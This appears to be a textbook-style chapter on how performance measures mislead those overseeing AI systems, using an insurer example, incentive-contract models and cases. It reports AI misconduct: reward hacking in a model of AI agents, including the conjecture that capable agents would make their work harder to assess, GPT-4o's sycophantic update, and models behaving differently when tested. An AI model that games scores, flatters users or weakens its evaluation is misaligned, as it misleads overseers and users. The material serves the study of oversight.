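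Mitchell and colleagues propose some signs of fading attention that can be detected without planting errors. Reviewers may spend less time on each case while approving just as many, disagree with the system less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign also has an innocent explanation. If Ana's average review falls from 20 minutes to 12, she may have stopped reading the attachments or she may have become better at the job. Her catch rate on planted errors can help the insurer tell which, if some of those errors can be caught only by reading the attachments.

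## When agreed measures mislead

Pursuing a measure that nobody disputes can make a system worse. Suppose the insurer's managers promise the technicians a bonus if the AI system's wrongful denials fall below 3% of claims. The technicians could earn it by instructing the system to pay every claim. Wrongful denials would fall to zero, but the insurer would also pay all 2,000 invalid claims a month. This would cost it 300,000, compared with 230,000 for the errors the system makes now.

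Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a known risk of public productivity targets. The figure can stay accurate. In the bonus example, wrongful denials really are zero, but a low rate no longer indicates that the insurer is handling claims well.

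The streetlight effect is the habit of measuring what is easy to record. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who drops his keys elsewhere but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. The insurer's software records how many seconds each decision takes, but counting wrongful denials requires a handler to work full time. A monthly report might therefore contain a page on speed and a line on errors. Such a report can mislead overseers even if nobody tries to improve the figures, and the problem gets worse if the managers then make speed a target.

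### Rewarding one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewarding measurable work can reduce the value of the whole job. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

A claims handler faces a similar choice. Suppose she divides her day between clearing claims, which the insurer counts, and phoning customers about doubtful evidence, which it does not. Both tasks are necessary, and the value of her day is:

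value = 100 × √(hours clearing claims × hours phoning customers)

On a fixed salary, she spends four hours clearing claims and four phoning customers, which produces 400. The insurer then offers a bonus for each claim cleared. She now spends seven hours clearing claims and two phoning customers, so she works an hour longer but produces only 374.

In the most extreme version of the model, a worker on a fixed wage will divide her time as her employer asks, but with any bonus for the measured task, she puts all her effort into it. The fixed wage is therefore better if the other task is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time. Commercial construction contracts often do, because the buyers can specify and check the quality of the work.

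More generally, the best bonus for an hour of measured work depends on what that hour displaces:

best bonus = (value of an hour of measured work − value of an hour of unmeasured work × hours displaced) / (1 + allowance for risk)

The allowance covers workers' dislike of pay that varies with a noisy measure. Suppose an hour of clearing claims is worth 60 and an hour of phoning is worth 100. If each extra hour of clearing displaces half an hour of phoning, the best bonus, ignoring the allowance, is 60 − 50 = 10. If it displaces 0.7 hours, the result is 60 − 70 = −10, so the insurer should pay no bonus even if it can count cleared claims perfectly. If the tasks help each other, the bonus should exceed 60.

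The model also gives a reason to divide jobs by how easily an employer can measure them. One handler could earn a bonus for clearing claims while another earned a fixed salary for phoning customers. The bonus would then not draw effort away from the phone calls, although the first handler might still rush the claims.

### How the pressure reaches an AI system

Training an AI system on feedback can have an effect similar to paying an employee a salary. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) warn that concentrating on a measurable task may make an AI system worse at an unmeasurable one. For example, a model trained on customers' ratings may learn to please them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a weaker incentive on the measurable task can sometimes be better.

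Choosing between versions by score favors whatever raises the score, even without training. Suppose technicians write 20 versions of the system's instructions, all of which would get 93% of claims right in use, and test each on a separate random sample of 400. By chance, the best version will score about 95.4% on average. The insurer can correct for this by testing the winner on fresh claims. But if some versions score well by neglecting something the test omits, such as the clarity of refusal letters, running the same test on fresh claims will not reveal the problem.

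Developers can also tune a system to the test. If it fails 14 of 200 stored claims, a technician could write a special instruction for each failure and raise the score to 100%, while the error rate on new claims stays at 7%. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because fixing known failures is an ordinary way to work.

### Is distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They argue that any agent trained under a limited evaluation will neglect the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between qualities according to these weights:

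weight on a measured quality = λ × its weight in the score + (1 − λ) × its true value

weight on an unmeasured quality = (1 − λ) × its true value

Here λ is how much the score, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose correct decisions and clear letters each have a true value of 1, but the score counts only decisions, also with a weight of 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent gives decisions a weight of 1 and letters a weight of 0.5.

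Suppose also that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. An equal split would produce √50 + √50 = 14.1. The agent instead spends 80 units on decisions and 20 on letters, which produces √80 + √20 = 13.4, about 5% less.

The example supports the basic argument, but "inevitable" is too strong. Wang and Huang say an overall score does not solve the problem, because a single number covers only one dimension of quality. But if that number added up decisions and letters at their true values, the agent would split its effort equally, so the distortion comes from wrong weights rather than from using one number. In practice, most scores will weight qualities somewhat wrongly, because designers do not know the right weights and graders overlook things.

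The paper also proposes a "distortion index", the agent's weight on a quality divided by the quality's true value. An index below 1 is meant to predict too little effort, even on a measured quality. In the example, though, if the score's weight on decisions falls from 1 to 0.8, the index for decisions is 0.9, but the agent still spends 76 units on them instead of the ideal 50. Because effort is limited, neglect depends on how the indexes compare with each other. Overseers can use the index to find the qualities most at risk of neglect, but they should not treat 1 as the threshold.

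Wang and Huang's most alarming claim is that distortion grows without limit as agents gain tools. If every pair of tools can interact, an agent with five tools has at least 15 things to check (five tools and ten pairs), and one with 20 tools has at least 210. Evaluators who can make three checks per tool would cover everything in the first case but only 29% in the second.

In this model, lower coverage can reduce distortion, but concentrating heavy rewards on a few measures increases it. Suppose there are many equally valuable qualities and the score covers one in ten of them instead of half. If each measured quality keeps its weight of 1, the loss falls from 5% to 3.5%, because the score influences less of what the agent does. If designers instead concentrate the original total weight on the remaining measures, the loss rises to 29%.

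The paper contains no experiments, and its assumption of fixed effort may exaggerate the conflict, since a better model could improve both decisions and letters. Wang and Huang acknowledge that qualities which improve together are distorted less. They also conjecture, without a complete proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would start to weaken the evaluation itself, for example by producing work that is harder to assess.

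### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. During training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

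Before release, the company had three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Tests on prepared questions | Generally good results |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

The hands-on testing did not explicitly cover flattery, and some experts were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for flattery either, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The company had to weigh the favourable figures against the testers' unease, and launched because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

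The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on what users liked. OpenAI normally examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other results, in such trials. If users reward agreeable answers, training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable, and this change will then look like an improvement in a trial that uses the same ratings. A more independent test would measure how often the model points out known flaws in plans it is asked about.

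The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI changed its review procedure as well as the model. It said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
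- add tests for flattery to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The company wrote this account itself, within days of the withdrawal. The account is good evidence that a release can pass its agreed tests and still be bad. It contains no test scores and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is weak evidence about which change was responsible.

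### Code written and code shipped

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging adds it to the main code. He and his colleagues tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

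Pull requests per developer were nearly double the baseline in the tenth month. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes in the output of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. It barely changed at the time of the announcement.

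The increase does not seem to come from engineers gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the added pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

The target left out the work of reviewing all this code. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, automated reviews soon covered more of them than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed and the rate of later fixes both stayed flat. Quality may have held up, but faults may also take longer to appear, or lighter reviews may miss them.

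The company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limits on its developers' use of the main tools. Developers also chose when to adopt them, so the study cannot establish the exact size of AI's effect.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later stages of getting code to users, studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The number of commits, or saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work more independently.

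The increase was much smaller for finished software. MIT Sloan reports that developers who used AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than those who did not. Together, the figures imply that each release involved about twice as many commits as before (2.8 / 1.3 = 2.15). App stores received more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to human work, developers would increase their use of AI relative to human work by only about 2.5%, because each depends on the other.

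This gap illustrates the streetlight effect better than Goodhart's law, because it could arise without anyone gaming a target. A manager who counted commits would have overestimated the increase in software reaching users. Quartz (2026) notes that the study leaves out companies' internal software and that some of the code may reach users later.

### Supervision by token use or by verified results

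Some companies have gone further and ranked staff by how many tokens they use. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models read and write, and suppliers charge for them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated two ways of supervising a coding agent. An AI model played the employee, who gave the agent a task and then either accepted the result or asked for more work. One set of instructions encouraged the employee to keep going. The other asked for a correct result at the lowest cost. Hidden tests then determined whether the code worked:

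| | Encouraged to use tokens | Encouraged to get verified results cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per task | 21,100 | 9,400 |
| All tasks solved | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Easy tasks solved | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Medium tasks solved | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Hard tasks solved | 39.8% | 25.0% |

Much of the extra work was wasted. In one pair of attempts, both agents' first answers were correct, but the token-maximising employee kept asking for checks and used 33,602 tokens instead of 7,696. In another pair, both first answers were wrong. The employee who kept asking questions found the fault and got it fixed, while the one trying to save money accepted the faulty code.

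The researchers told the simulated employees when to continue and when to stop, so the simulation does not show that token targets make real employees behave this way. When the researchers stated only the goal, the efficiency gain was small and could have been due to chance.

The proposed replacement, verified results per unit of cost, can also mislead. Extra work raises this ratio only if it produces results more cheaply than the work done so far. Suppose the insurer's system spends about 0.50 for each correct decision, and a second look at difficult claims would cost 5 for each error it prevented. The second look would lower the ratio, even though each error costs the insurer about 330. The insurer should instead subtract the cost of the work from the value of its results.

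### Paired measures and outcome checks

A paired measure tracks what is likely to get worse when the first measure improves. The insurer's specification already pairs the wrongful denial rate with the expected cost of all errors. If the technicians made the system pay every claim, the wrongful denial rate would fall to zero, but the expected cost would rise from 23 to 30 per claim and reveal the problem.

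The software company could similarly have paired merged pull requests with the number of pull requests per reviewer and the share approved without comment. Reviewers might then type "looks fine" on everything, so somebody would still have to read a sample of the reviews. Paired metrics also protect only what they measure, so an insurer that tracks both kinds of error can still send confusing letters.

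Checking outcomes reduces how much overseers have to anticipate. Counting releases is more informative than counting commits, and checking whether people use the releases is more informative still. But outcomes often arrive late and depend on causes other than the work being judged. An app can fail because of poor marketing, for example, so its developers should not take all the blame. An insurer can use quick activity measures to find problems and a random sample of decisions to judge its AI system.

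### Unannounced audits and fresh test cases

If handlers know that the analyst always samples claims from the first week of the month, they can take more care that week. Drawing claims at random after they have been decided removes that opportunity. It also makes it harder for an AI model to behave differently when it is being tested, because the sampled claims come from ordinary use.

Xu and colleagues model audits with fines for employees who approve defective work. In theory, employees take the right amount of care when:

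probability of an audit × fine = damage from a defect

If the insurer checks one claim in 20 and a wrongful denial costs 400, the fine would have to be 8,000. No employer could reasonably charge a handler that much for one mistake, though a supply contract might include such a penalty. The formula also assumes that the person who pays is indifferent to risk.

Penalties can also make people too cautious. In one simulated scenario, sharing the value of correct work while fining employees for defects reduced defective deliveries from 61.3 to 2.9 a week, but correct deliveries also fell from 38.3 to 19.4. Handlers who feared a fine might pass too many claims to colleagues. The insurer has good reason to use unannounced audits to find errors, but much less evidence to support large fines for the errors they find.

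Replacing test cases regularly makes tuning easier to detect. The insurer could replace 50 of its 200 stored claims each quarter with comparable recent ones that the technicians have not seen. If a new version gets 99% of the old claims right but only 86% of the new ones, the technicians have probably tuned it to the old set. With only 50 new claims, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

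The insurer should replace the cases but keep the definition of an error, so that it can still compare results with earlier quarters. It should replace a measure itself only when there is evidence that the measure no longer reflects what overseers care about.

### Judgement beside the numbers

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) begins with companies that "got what they paid for". Sears, for instance, paid mechanics based on the profits from repairs customers authorised, and some mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric combined pay for output with a bonus based on managers' assessments of cooperation, innovation and dependability. This bonus made up half of a worker's pay in a typical year.

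In their model, effort sometimes improves the objective measure more than the real result, and sometimes less. The more this relationship varies, the smaller the bonus on the measure should be:

best bonus = full value of the result / (1 + variance)

Suppose a unit of effort raises the measure by 0.5 on half of all days and by 1.5 on the rest. The variance of this effect is 0.25, so the best bonus is 80% of the full value. If effort instead raises the measure by 0 on half of days and by 2 on the rest, the variance is 1 and the best bonus is 50%. A manager who can see the real result can then reward work that the measure doesn't capture.

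The difficulty is that a court cannot enforce a promise to reward good work as the manager sees it. The company could deny that the work was good and keep the money. It has a financial reason to pay only if the future value of being trusted is at least as large as the bonus:

yearly gain from being trusted / discount rate ≥ bonus

A better objective measure can destroy a useful system of judgement. Suppose a company promises a discretionary bonus of 1,000, the discount rate is 10%, and trust is worth 120 a year more to the company than relying on the objective measure alone. Keeping the promise is worth 1,200, so the company pays. If a better objective measure reduces the yearly gain to 80, keeping the promise is worth only 800, so the company would break it. Workers who foresee this will ignore the promised bonus.

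But if the objective measure is too poor to support a profitable relationship by itself, improving it can make the relationship more valuable and allow a larger discretionary bonus.

This argument concerns trust between people, so it applies to the insurer's dealings with its supplier and staff rather than to the AI model. Suppose the claims director promises the supplier a bonus if she judges that refusal letters have become clearer. If the supplier expects her to withhold the bonus even if the letters improve, it will concentrate on the error rate instead. Expert testers likewise need to believe that managers will take their concerns seriously. If managers keep overruling them because the figures look good, they may stop reporting problems that the figures miss.

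A trusted assessor can still be wrong, and unaided ratings can reflect the rater more than the system. The insurer can ask testers to write down their concerns, with an example of the behaviour that worries them, before they see the scores. A concern should then lead to a specific test, and a serious one should delay the release until that test is complete.

The insurer should also record what happens after each warning. If testers object to ten of 50 updates and two of the ten prove harmful, blocking all ten would stop eight harmless ones. Spending a day investigating each of the ten would probably be worthwhile if a harmful update could affect thousands of customers.
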